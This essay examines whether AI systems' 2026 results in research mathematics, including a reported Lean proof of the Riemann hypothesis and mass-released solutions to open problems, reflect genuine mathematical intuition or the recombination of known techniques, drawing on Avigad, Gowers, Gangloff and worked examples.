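# Measuring AI intuition in research mathematics: big-picture understanding or known techniques

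## What mathematical intuition is, and why solving problems does not measure it

Mathematical intuition is the ability to judge, before a proof exists, what is true, what is worth asking and which approach will work. Mathematicians have written about it for more than a century, mostly from memory of their own successes. Nobody had much need to measure it, because proofs served as a proxy. A person who settled a hard open problem had almost always seen something that everyone else had missed. AI systems now settle such problems too, and it is no longer clear that a proof is evidence of intuition.

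In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is formal, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

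Those checks test whether a proof is correct, but not how its steps were found or whether anything in the process counts as understanding, and opinions on that differ. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest mental endeavour. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, respond that a proof should be something people can share and learn from. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But an unreadable proof is weak evidence about the system that found it, because a system could have excellent judgement about what to try next and still write a proof that nobody can follow.

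### The work around the proof

Proving theorems is only part of what a research mathematician does. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) describe research as a loop in which someone spots a pattern, states a conjecture (a precise statement proposed as true without a proof), and then tries both to prove it and to break it with a counterexample (an object that shows a general statement to be false). Mathematicians also make choices that rarely reach the published paper, such as which question is worth two years of work, which picture from another field might help, and when to drop an approach that isn't working.

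In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, recalls a theorem he proved about Garside categories, an abstract kind of algebraic structure. The proof took only a few pages, and neither proving the theorem nor writing down its exact statement was difficult. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that the intuition behind a result can be hard even when the proof is easy.

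Sometimes a mathematician contributes just by noticing something. John McKay noticed that 196,883, a number from the study of a vast symmetry structure called the Monster, is one less than 196,884, which appears in the theory of modular forms, a distant part of mathematics. Most such coincidences mean nothing, but McKay picked one that mattered. Colleagues found a connection so far-fetched that they named it "moonshine", and Richard Borcherds received a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving it.

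Henri Poincaré observed that anyone can form new combinations of known mathematical things, but that there are infinitely many of them and most are of no interest. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote in a passage quoted in *DeepMath-Creative* (Chen et al., 2025). Jacques Hadamard, who questioned fellow mathematicians for a 1945 book on the psychology of invention, reported that most of them thought in vague images rather than in words or formulas. George Pólya set out rules for guessing. For example, confirming a surprising consequence of a conjecture does not prove the conjecture, but it should raise one's confidence in it. His rules govern heuristic arguments, which make a statement plausible or predict a quantity without proving it. William Thurston held that the product of mathematics is understanding, and that theorems are valuable for what they add to it.

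None of this measures intuition, but Poincaré's version suggests a reason for caution in measuring it. A solver's possible approaches form a search tree, with a branch for every choice. Discernment lets a mathematician drop branches without exploring them (the mathematician Timothy Gowers speaks of a "nose" for progress). People depend heavily on it because they can explore only a few branches in a lifetime. A solver that can explore a million can reach the same result with far less discernment, so the result alone doesn't show how much it has.

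### Understanding as a bundle of abilities

Mathematicians keep re-proving theorems that they already know to be true, which would be odd if proofs were only certificates. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes this habit as a clue to what understanding is, and one of the examples goes back to Diophantus. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product: 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². High-school algebra shows that this always happens:

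(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Multiply out both sides and they agree. That proves the theorem and leaves it looking like a lucky accident.

A different proof uses complex numbers a + bi in which a and b are integers. The norm of such a number is its product with its mirror image a − bi, which equals a² + b². The mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, and every norm is a sum of two squares, so the theorem follows. Someone who has grasped this argument can also see, without much calculation, that numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave the same way, because √−2 can take the place of i.

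The two proofs therefore differ in what a reader can do after reading them, and Avigad bases a general account of understanding on that difference. On this account, understanding a proof means being able to justify its steps and to discover it and others like it. Understanding the concept of a group, the algebraist's tool for studying symmetry, means being able to state the definition, recognise examples, distinguish different sorts of group and apply the theorems. The list of abilities is open-ended and depends on context, which Avigad regards as a virtue because ordinary talk of understanding is vague in the same places. The account applies whether the abilities belong to a student, an algorithm, a neural network or a community.

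This helps with AI because we can ask what a machine can do instead of arguing about whether it *really* understands. It also explains why one solved problem is weak evidence of an ability. We recognize an ability by success across variations of a problem, and a single proof shows success on only one.

A big enough lookup table could pass any finite list of tests, and few people would credit it with understanding. Avigad's account suggests a reply to this objection, because the abilities it describes are more than outward behaviour. They depend on one another, as adding long numbers depends on adding single digits and keeping track of place value. A tester can therefore check whether a system with the advanced ability also has the simpler ones it depends on, and whether it fails where a reasoner would. These checks make a lookup table easier to detect, but a big enough one could still pass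 them.

Twenty years ago, Avigad saw no way to say anything substantial about intuition and studied explicit methods instead. Older theorem-proving programs followed explicit rules and soon got lost among the options. Language models, Avigad writes, are good at suggesting promising directions even when they get the details wrong. If Avigad is right, machines developed something like hunches before they could reason reliably, contrary to the popular picture in which machines calculate and humans have hunches. This is an expert's impression from using the systems and still needs to be tested, but it is a reason not to assume that intuition must come last.

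### One creativity or several

If understanding has several parts, creativity may too. Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that new mathematical ideas have come about in at least four distinct ways.

The first is reflection on practice, where mathematicians turn something they already do into an object of study. In 1936, Alan Turing formalised the work of a human clerk following a rulebook as the Turing machine. Another is analogy from the sciences. In the 1950s, nobody could tell in general when two Bernoulli shifts, which are idealised models of endless coin-tossing or dice-rolling, were equivalent. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed the idea of entropy from physics and used it to assign a number to each system. In 1970, Donald Ornstein proved that two Bernoulli shifts are equivalent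 exactly when they have the same entropy.

In problem-driven construction, mathematicians create a new concept to answer a question that has resisted solution. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula in radicals solves equations of degree five. Some equations of that degree do have such solutions, but no list of examples could explain which. Évariste Galois explained it by attaching to each equation a group of permutations of its roots. Finally, mathematicians connect distant fields. In Gangloff's example, from 2021, a neural network found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric properties of knots, and a human mathematician then supplied the theorem that explained it.

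A further distinction applies to all four. People sometimes pursue a claim because they have seen a pattern, and sometimes because they want what would follow from it. The Collatz conjecture is an example of the first. It says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Every number anyone has tried does so. Gangloff uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the second. Gerhard Frey took a hypothetical solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ and built from it the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which, Frey proposed, would lack a property named modularity. Ken Ribet proved that it would. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, then proved that every curve of the relevant type is modular, so the hypothetical solution cannot exist. Frey's curve had no purpose apart from this argument, but the example is a little less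 tidy than Gangloff makes it, since number theorists had conjectured modularity decades earlier for reasons unrelated to Fermat.

Gangloff thinks current AI systems recombine moves they have learned, so they can search well among candidates of a known type but cannot invent a new type. On this view, most of the mechanisms have one part that these systems can do and another that they cannot.

| Mechanism | Within reach, on Gangloff's view | Out of reach, on Gangloff's view |
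| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflection on practice | Scoring a proposed formalisation by how much follows from it | Choosing which practice to formalise |
| Analogy from the sciences | Perhaps later, if models learn physics by intervening in simulated worlds | Most of it, for now |
| Problem-driven construction | Finding an example or a counterexample | A new theory that reorganises a field |
| Bridging distant fields | Spotting a link between quantities computable on both sides | Building a link where none exists |
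| Strategic conjecture | Working back from a goal to lemmas of a familiar kind | Inventing an object, like Frey's curve, that makes the goal reachable |

Gangloff also makes a bolder claim, that these mechanisms do not substitute for one another, so skill in one will not carry over to the rest. Gangloff argues for this claim but does not show it. The argument relies on the historical cases, the observation that nearly all headline results from self-directed AI discovery produce an example or a counterexample, and a conjecture about how the underlying neural networks work. No experiment gives the same systems tasks from two mechanisms and checks whether performance on both improves together.

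Not all of the cases support the claim. Kolmogorov is the example of analogy, but he also axiomatised probability theory in 1933, which looks a lot like formalising an existing practice. Gangloff also concedes that the hard halves of three rows in the table (problem-driven construction, bridging and strategic conjecture) might be a single constructive move with three different triggers. If they are, skill should transfer among them. The pattern in AI results reflects only the results available in August 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is a universal statement, so proving it is not a search for an example. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that the claimed proof took months of expert guidance, so it hardly counts as self-directed. To Gangloff's credit, the paper calls its central claim a bet that could lose, and asks evaluators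 to report scores separately for each mechanism, which is necessary to test the claim.

*DeepMath-Creative* classifies creativity by what it produces instead of how the result was reached. Its criteria are new concepts (the group, the topological space), new methods (the calculus of variations) and new examples, such as Karl Weierstrass's function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable nowhere. The same result can fall into different categories under the two schemes. Google's research agent Aletheia worked out a family of constants in number theory by finding a connection to the symmetries of finite sets. Chen and Jiang, who belong to the DeepMath team, count this as a conceptual discovery. On Gangloff's scheme it would probably be the easier kind of bridging, since the theory it connected to already existed.

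*DeepMath-Creative* tests only one of its three criteria, new examples, because a mathematician can check an example but has no comparable way to certify a concept as new. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Each of its 179 problems, set at undergraduate and master's level, asks the model to prove or refute a statement. An answer that starts in the wrong direction scores 0, one with the right direction but a flawed argument scores 0.5, and a complete answer scores 1. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of five models from early 2025, got full marks on 133 problems. The team concluded that such success probably comes from recombining memorised patterns. The scores don't establish this, because the main evidence is that models did worse on harder problems, and a thoroughly creative solver would also do worse on them.

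### What a correct answer leaves open

One of those 179 problems is to decide whether gHg⁻¹ must equal H when H is an infinite subgroup of a group G, g is an element of G, and gHg⁻¹ lies inside H. It need not, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered a proof that it must. If H consists of the shifts of the number line by whole numbers and g is doubling, then gHg⁻¹ consists of the shifts by even numbers, which are only some of the shifts in H.

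Another system could have produced this counterexample by reasoning that doubling stretches each shift and so skips half of the shifts, by recalling the example from a textbook, or by trying forty groups and keeping the one that worked. The answer and the score would be the same in each case. The central difficulty in inferring intuition from solved problems is that insight, recall and many attempts can all lead to the same correct proof.

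Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 study that the model's developer xAI commissioned, has real examples. One is a competition problem: rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and find where it meets its image in the fourth quadrant. Every leading model at the time solved it by grinding. They derived the equation of the rotated curve, substituted, and faced

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

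A person with an eye for symmetry notices that, for this parabola, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The reflection does not move points on that line, so it is enough to find where the line meets the parabola, which only requires solving x² + √3x − 4 = 0. This quadratic is a factor of the quartic, so both routes reach the same point, and checking the answer against a key does not show which route was used.

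Recall helped with a much harder problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a game in which one player must arrange for roads between cities to connect everything without crossing. The winning strategy produces what specialists call a Gabriel graph. Probably no contestant had heard of these graphs, but Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several agents in parallel, used established facts about them to get further than earlier models, though its proof still contained an error. Epoch AI attributed the progress to background knowledge rather than to new ways of solving problems. The extreme case of recall is contamination, in which the answer to a test, or a close template for it, is in the AI's training data or within reach of its search tools. Of the ten research questions that the First Proof project published in February 2026 to test AI systems, two already had solutions in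 the literature.

Allowing many attempts can hide how rarely a system succeeds. A system that solves a problem on 5% of tries has about an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries (1 − 0.95³²), though someone or something still has to pick out the successful one. When the evaluation group MathArena tested Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it had the model write 32 answers to each problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders saw only the winner. In the group's earlier work, this method had almost doubled performance on proofs.

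Human mathematicians also rely on recall and repeated attempts, but Bessis argues that solving a conjecture counted as evidence of insight because people are bad at both. A professional reads a few hundred papers out of millions, and proving theorems is so hard for a human brain that the only way forward was to build new concepts patiently until the proof came within reach. A big theorem was therefore reliable evidence that its author had found a new idea. It is weaker evidence for a system that has absorbed most of the literature because, as Bessis argues, past work contains an enormous stock of results that nobody has yet combined. Combining them may be enough to solve some open problems.

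"Creative" can mean that the output is original, meaning new to mathematics, or that the process was insightful, and either can be true without the other.

Adam Wagner used a small neural network to disprove a conjecture in graph theory, the study of networks of points and edges. According to the conjecture, in any connected graph with n points, where n is at least 3, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix plus the largest number of edges that share no endpoints is at least √(n − 1) + 1. Wagner looked for a counterexample with 19 points by training the neural network to decide whether to keep each of the 171 possible edges. As Chen and Jiang describe it, the procedure generates many graphs, scores them, keeps the best few per cent, adjusts the network to produce more like those, and repeats. It produced a counterexample after about 5,000 rounds. The result was original, but the neural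 network produced it without any concept of a graph, using an encoding and a score supplied by Wagner, who understood what graphs are.

The opposite happened to Bessis. The best idea of his career, a construction he named divided Garside categories, turned out to be essentially equivalent to one that already existed in algebraic K-theory, a different branch of mathematics. A referee with perfect knowledge of the literature could have marked it down as unoriginal, even though the process that led to it was extremely insightful.

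A thorough enough literature search can sometimes establish whether an idea is original. It is harder to assess how the model arrived at it. Chen and Jiang note that existing training methods reward the final result, and that hardly any signal captures insight or analogy along the way. Even originality can be misjudged, since a construction may be new to the model but common knowledge among specialists.

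Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A benchmark of hard problems has good construct validity as a test of solving hard problems, but much less as a test of intuition, because a system can do well on it without judging anything in advance. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that it could not measure, among other things, making interesting conjectures, generalising existing results, or applying techniques from one field to another that looks unrelated.

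## What solved open problems reveal about originality

Specialists can still learn something about originality from a solved problem by listing the ideas the proof depends on and searching the literature for each one. They can also ask how large a hint a good mathematician in the field would have needed to find the proof. If "try this known construction" would have been enough, the system did something useful that several people could have done. If every hint they can think of would give the proof away, the case for originality is much stronger.

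Judging whether a result is original is a different job from checking that it is correct. In August 2026 a research version of Claude wrote a paper about the zeros of the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, work out how the results related to earlier work, while another employee worked with Claude on a formal proof in Lean. A Lean proof can't show that a result is new, so that judgement rested on two employees of the company that made the model.

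Sometimes the best judge of an AI solution's originality is the person whose idea it used. Roman Sauer's favourite trick for problems about manifolds (spaces that look flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does) is to replace the manifold with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work. In October, the trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered extremely different. He called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses.

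A list of the techniques used would correctly classify the trick as known. But no one had suggested in the literature that it be used on those problems, and the person who knew it best was stunned to see it there. Its use could be a sign of insight, but it is also what one would expect from a system that had read everything and tried many known tricks on many problems.

### Why so many famous results were counterexamples

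In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Timothy Gowers tried to work out whether AI's mathematical work is better described as big-picture understanding or as the use of known techniques. He was writing on 12 August, a few days after OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems. AI systems had proved difficult theorems by then, but almost all of their most famous results were examples or counterexamples.

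The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², a point well inside a grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. Larger numbers can have more such representations, so larger grids give more neighbours per point, though the number grows very slowly. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better: for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then.

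In July, Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and announced it in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). At each point, such a map changes small areas or volumes by some factor. According to the conjecture, if this factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. In the example, the factor is 1, and the map that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

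OpenAI's ten August results included the first known non-sofic group. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. In another of the ten, OpenAI proved that the multicolour Ramsey number for triangles grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours increases. For k colours, this is the smallest N such that any way of colouring the lines between every pair of N points produces a triangle of a single colour. For two colours it is 6.

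Gowers had once worked on an equivalent form of the colouring problem, which involves finding the fewest triangle-free networks that cover every pair among n points. One method is to number the points in binary and let each network join the points that differ in one particular digit. Three points can't all differ from one another in a binary digit, so no triangle appears, and 20 networks are enough for a million points. Base 5 reduces this to 18. The ten connections among five points split into a pentagon and a pentagram, neither of which contains a triangle, so each of the nine base-5 digits requires two networks. With both methods, the number of networks grows in proportion to log n. OpenAI's result means that a cleverer choice of networks makes the number grow more slowly than log n.

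Gowers had been looking for such a choice, so for him the result was an example of something he weakly expected. Many others believed that the growth was exponential, and for them it was a counterexample. The non-sofic group is similar, because few if any experts strongly believed that every group was sofic. Whether people call an object a counterexample depends partly on what they expected.

Logical form doesn't settle it either. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved a result about sums of primes:

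there is an N such that, for every odd n ≥ N, there are primes p, q and r with p + q + r = n.

In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved a result about normed spaces:

there is a c > 0 such that, for every n, there are n-dimensional normed spaces X and Y with d(X, Y) ≥ cn.

A normed space is a way of measuring length, determined by the shape of its unit ball, which may be round, a cube or any other symmetric convex body. The distance d(X, Y) measures how badly two such shapes match after the best possible stretching and shearing. In n dimensions, a theorem of Fritz John implies that this distance is at most n, but the familiar shapes are all within about √n of one another. Gluskin built shapes from randomly chosen points and showed that two of them are very likely to be at least cn apart, where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n.

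The two statements have nearly the same form, yet everyone would call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Gowers explains that the difficulty lies in different places. Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to a given n. Gluskin could easily write down n-dimensional spaces, and the whole difficulty was making them far apart.

People who prove theorems also spend much of their time looking for things that might exist, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. A simple random model of the primes already explains why it should be true, but proving it requires finding a technique that makes the model rigorous, which is also an existence problem. A system that is especially good at existence problems would therefore be better at proving theorems too.

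Gowers concludes that the run of counterexamples is probably a side effect of two more obvious strengths. Language models know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to fail many times before they succeed. They should do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none especially novel, until one works. Some ways of finding examples fit this description, such as running through the standard examples in a field, choosing an object at random and showing that it probably has the right properties, or building it bit by bit so that each step satisfies one more requirement. Other ways take more judgement. For instance, a mathematician might leave the object almost unspecified, start proving that it works, and add properties one at a time as the proof requires them. Gowers thought people's "nose" for progress might give them an advantage there for a while.

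His evidence was informal. Experts often reported being amazed that a problem had been solved, then reading the proof and deciding that a suitable specialist could have found it quite easily with a small hint. But they made that estimate after seeing the answer, when the right direction no longer looked like one of hundreds, so hindsight bias may have led them to underestimate how much of a hint the specialist would have needed.

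The amount of computation used is evidence against the crudest version of the search explanation, in which a system tries every possibility. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find solutions to all ten August problems would cost roughly $2,000. For the larger October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates 1 to 20 million tokens per result. That is far more than anyone would write about a problem, but a search tree with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion endings, so a system that finds a deep proof with 20 million tokens can't be visiting every branch. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), similarly thought that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find that counterexample. The systems must therefore be choosing which branches to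 try. They may start with whatever worked on similar problems in the literature, which would fit Gowers's account and require much less than deep insight.

### What the later counts show

Counts of solved problems do not suggest that AI systems have a special talent for counterexamples. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the human baseline needed to interpret that figure. Among the 300 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results and about a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade.

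The difference between a fifth and a quarter is small. In a sample of 60 results, it would be 12 against 15, and reclassifying three results would remove it. The counts make it hard to argue that AI systems are unusually good at finding counterexamples, though they don't show that the systems are worse at it than people. The counts also weaken Gangloff's similar observation about self-directed AI discovery.

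These results are hard to classify, for the reasons Gowers gave. Leech and colleagues contrast counterexamples with "general" results, which they describe as proving or disproving a universal statement, but mathematicians usually disprove a universal statement by giving a counterexample. The October release includes awkward cases. It shows that the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture in topology is false, which sounds like a counterexample. It also shows that Thompson's group F is not amenable, meaning roughly that there is no fair way to take averages over it. Specialists had argued about this one group for decades, and someone counting could reasonably call the answer either a counterexample or a general result.

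The counts undermine the pattern that Gowers set out to explain more than they undermine his explanation. He had already rejected the idea that AI systems have an affinity for counterexamples, and attributed the pattern to their knowledge and persistence instead. The pattern may have come from looking only at the most famous results, when there were few of them. A counterexample to a famous conjecture is often quick to check and easy to report, which would help it become famous sooner.

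Such counts can't measure insight. Gluskin's random shapes were a beautiful new idea even though the result was an example, and plenty of universal theorems follow from routine arguments. Measuring how large a hint each proof needed would be more informative, but specialists would first have to read the proofs. Henry Wilton, one of the contributors to Proofs and Prompts, expected the reading to take months and found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

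The success rate is more revealing than the share of counterexamples. Wilton complained that OpenAI had not said how it chose the problems or how often it failed. According to Leech and colleagues, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so 372 results is a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI classes 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Gowers's explanation applies here at a larger scale, since a system that attempts 4,000 problems doesn't need to judge in advance which ones it can solve. Outsiders can also see very little of what the model tried and dropped within each problem, because OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the results.

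Many mathematicians were nevertheless deeply impressed. Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the field's major open problems there. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), credited the papers with clever new ideas and had no doubt that mathematicians who understood those ideas could use them to do many new things. People can check this prediction by seeing which papers others build on. Nicholas Williams accepted that solving problems may no longer distinguish mathematicians, but pointed out that they also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. The 372 results don't measure the ability to come up with good conjectures, because people had posed the problems.

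### Who supplied the ideas for the Riemann hypothesis

The most celebrated theorem in the October release was a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function control how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that these real parts are all exactly 1/2. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, then the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^θ. Before October, nobody had proved such a limit on the real parts for any θ below 1. OpenAI's model proved one for θ = 7/8. For x = 10⁴⁰, this limits the error to around 10³⁵, whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10²⁰.

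Tim Santens had regarded such a result as "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. But under the heading of originality, they also quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by elimination, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. These opinions can all be right, because a result can astonish people even when its method does not. Only the method is evidence of whether the system had a new idea.

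The full proof followed on 20 November. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the evening before asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things any more. Alpöge has described in some detail how he and Claude found the proof. He shares the credit, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account lets us trace several of the ideas.

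Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in the late 1960s found a new way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The simpler problem is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system with q elements. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over, in the way that (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when one counts them like this. If there are N solutions and the polynomial is zero m times over at each, then

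mN ≤ D, and so N ≤ D/m.

The number m is called the multiplicity. As it increases, one part of the error in the final estimate shrinks like q/m and another grows like m, ignoring constants. The sum q/m + m is smallest when m = √q, where it equals 2√q, which is the square-root accuracy that a Riemann hypothesis requires.

To work for ordinary whole numbers, the method needed a substitute for multiplicity. One checks that a polynomial has a repeated zero at a point by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

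By his own account, Alpöge supplied the overall direction. He had been combining two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where the same combination might work for the primes. He had also recognised an argument in OpenAI's October release as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, so another company's AI contributed too. The ideas from the toy problem led him and Claude to theta lifts, an established construction that turns a highly symmetric function of one kind into one of another kind. They considered applying theta lifts in a chain, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. Claude then proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X.

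Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but immediately asked what else the length could have been. Both reactions make sense. Stepanov's compromise gives the square root in the finite case, so someone who already had the chain in mind might well have guessed its length. But a chain of √X lifts grows without limit as X grows, so proposing one takes some boldness. Alpöge was astonished even though he knew Stepanov's argument and had the toy problem in front of him, which suggests that the missing hint was not small.

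Most of the other ingredients are recognisable. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and finds one hard estimate among them. The chains of theta lifts, together with known tools from algebraic number theory, show that certain sums over primes stay below roughly √x over long ranges of x. Two well-understood steps then finish the proof. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push the sums over that limit, so no such zero exists, and the symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2.

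| Part of the argument | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Using multiplicity to get square-root accuracy | Stepanov, for finite number systems |
| Moving from a toy problem to the primes | Alpöge |
| Theta lifts | Existing literature |
| Chaining the lifts | Alpöge and Claude together |
| A chain of about √X lifts | Claude |
| Technical work on the more advanced symmetric functions | Mostly Claude, since Alpöge says he has little mastery of them |

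The table is only as reliable as Alpöge's account. Claude compiled the timeline that accompanies it, and where Claude was the expert, Alpöge says he was more or less paraphrasing a machine-written summary. He mentions tens of moments like the one about √X but describes only that one. On this evidence, Claude made at least one striking suggestion within a programme that a person had set up. We don't know whether Claude would have chosen Stepanov's argument as a starting point by itself.

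Specialists haven't yet finished analysing the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a 265-page draft that includes a census of the published results the Lean code relies on, which is needed to judge the proof's originality. The draft of 22 November still reduced the central estimate to 13 statements without proving any of them outright. Work on the code has gone faster. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version that cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, so the original length was a poor guide to how much thought the theorem needs.

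### A proof as surprising as the cap-set solution

Gowers wrote that AI systems would have cleared the hurdle if one of them produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did.

The card game Set is a small version of the cap-set problem. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a line if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a line has 20 of the 81 cards. With n features there are 3ⁿ cards, and the problem is to find how the size of the largest collection without a line grows with n. For two decades the best upper bounds were not much better than 3ⁿ/n, and they came from Fourier analysis, which represents a set as a sum of waves.

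Then Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new argument for a closely related problem, and within days Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt independently adapted it to cap sets. The new bound was about 2.756ⁿ. For n = 1,000, the trivial bound is around a thousand times larger than the old bound and more than 10³⁶ times larger than the new one.

In Tao's version of the argument, the values of each feature are written as 0, 1 and 2, and calculations are modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0. Three different cards x, y and z form a line exactly when x + y + z = 0 on every feature. Multiplying the expression 1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)² over all n features i gives 1 if the sum is 0 on every feature, and 0 otherwise. Within a collection that has no lines, the product is 1 only when x, y and z are the same card.

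Building a table of values with this pattern takes at least as many simple pieces as there are cards in the collection, where a simple piece is a function of one card times a function of the other two. But multiplying out the product gives terms of degree at most 2n, so in every term at least one of the three cards has degree at most 2n/3. Grouping the terms by that card builds the table from at most 3M simple pieces, where M is the number of low-degree terms available. The collection therefore has at most 3M cards, and M is at most about 2.756ⁿ.

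Specialists already knew nearly all the ingredients of this proof, such as polynomials, degrees and counting pieces, so a list of them would make it look unoriginal. It surprised people because nobody had seen how those ingredients could help with this problem. Gowers recalls that the new bound was far better than the old ones, that the method was completely different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a burst of work followed as others found out what it could do. He adds that a convincing AI proof should seem natural in hindsight and be hard to find by accident.

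This standard depends on one person's surprise, and Gowers admits that an idea that looks original may be in the training data without anyone having noticed. He has suggested experiments with weaker models that have had limited access to the literature. Still, the standard is stricter than judging a proof by the fame of the problem it solves, and it can be applied to the strongest results so far.

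Some earlier results have impressed experts. Jared Lichtman spent four years on a conjecture of Erdős about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem, on which Lichtman is a leading expert, he said the solution was from The Book, in which Erdős imagined God keeping the most elegant proofs. His praise is evidence of the proof's elegance, but Gowers's test also depends on whether the method helps with other problems.

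The proof of the Riemann hypothesis certainly went far beyond the best earlier result, θ = 7/8, which was less than two months old. The method's originality is harder to judge. Mathematicians have tried for decades to carry arguments from finite number systems over to the primes, so the method's descent from Stepanov is not surprising in itself, but the chain of √X lifts seems to be. Yates suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake. Go players could study that move within the game it helped to win, but number theorists do not yet have a complete explanation they can read, let alone a new technique they can use elsewhere. Tao, whose lecture McBurnett quotes, distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its "right proof", and the test can hardly be met until something closer to the right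 proof exists. Even then, part of the credit for the idea would belong to Alpöge.

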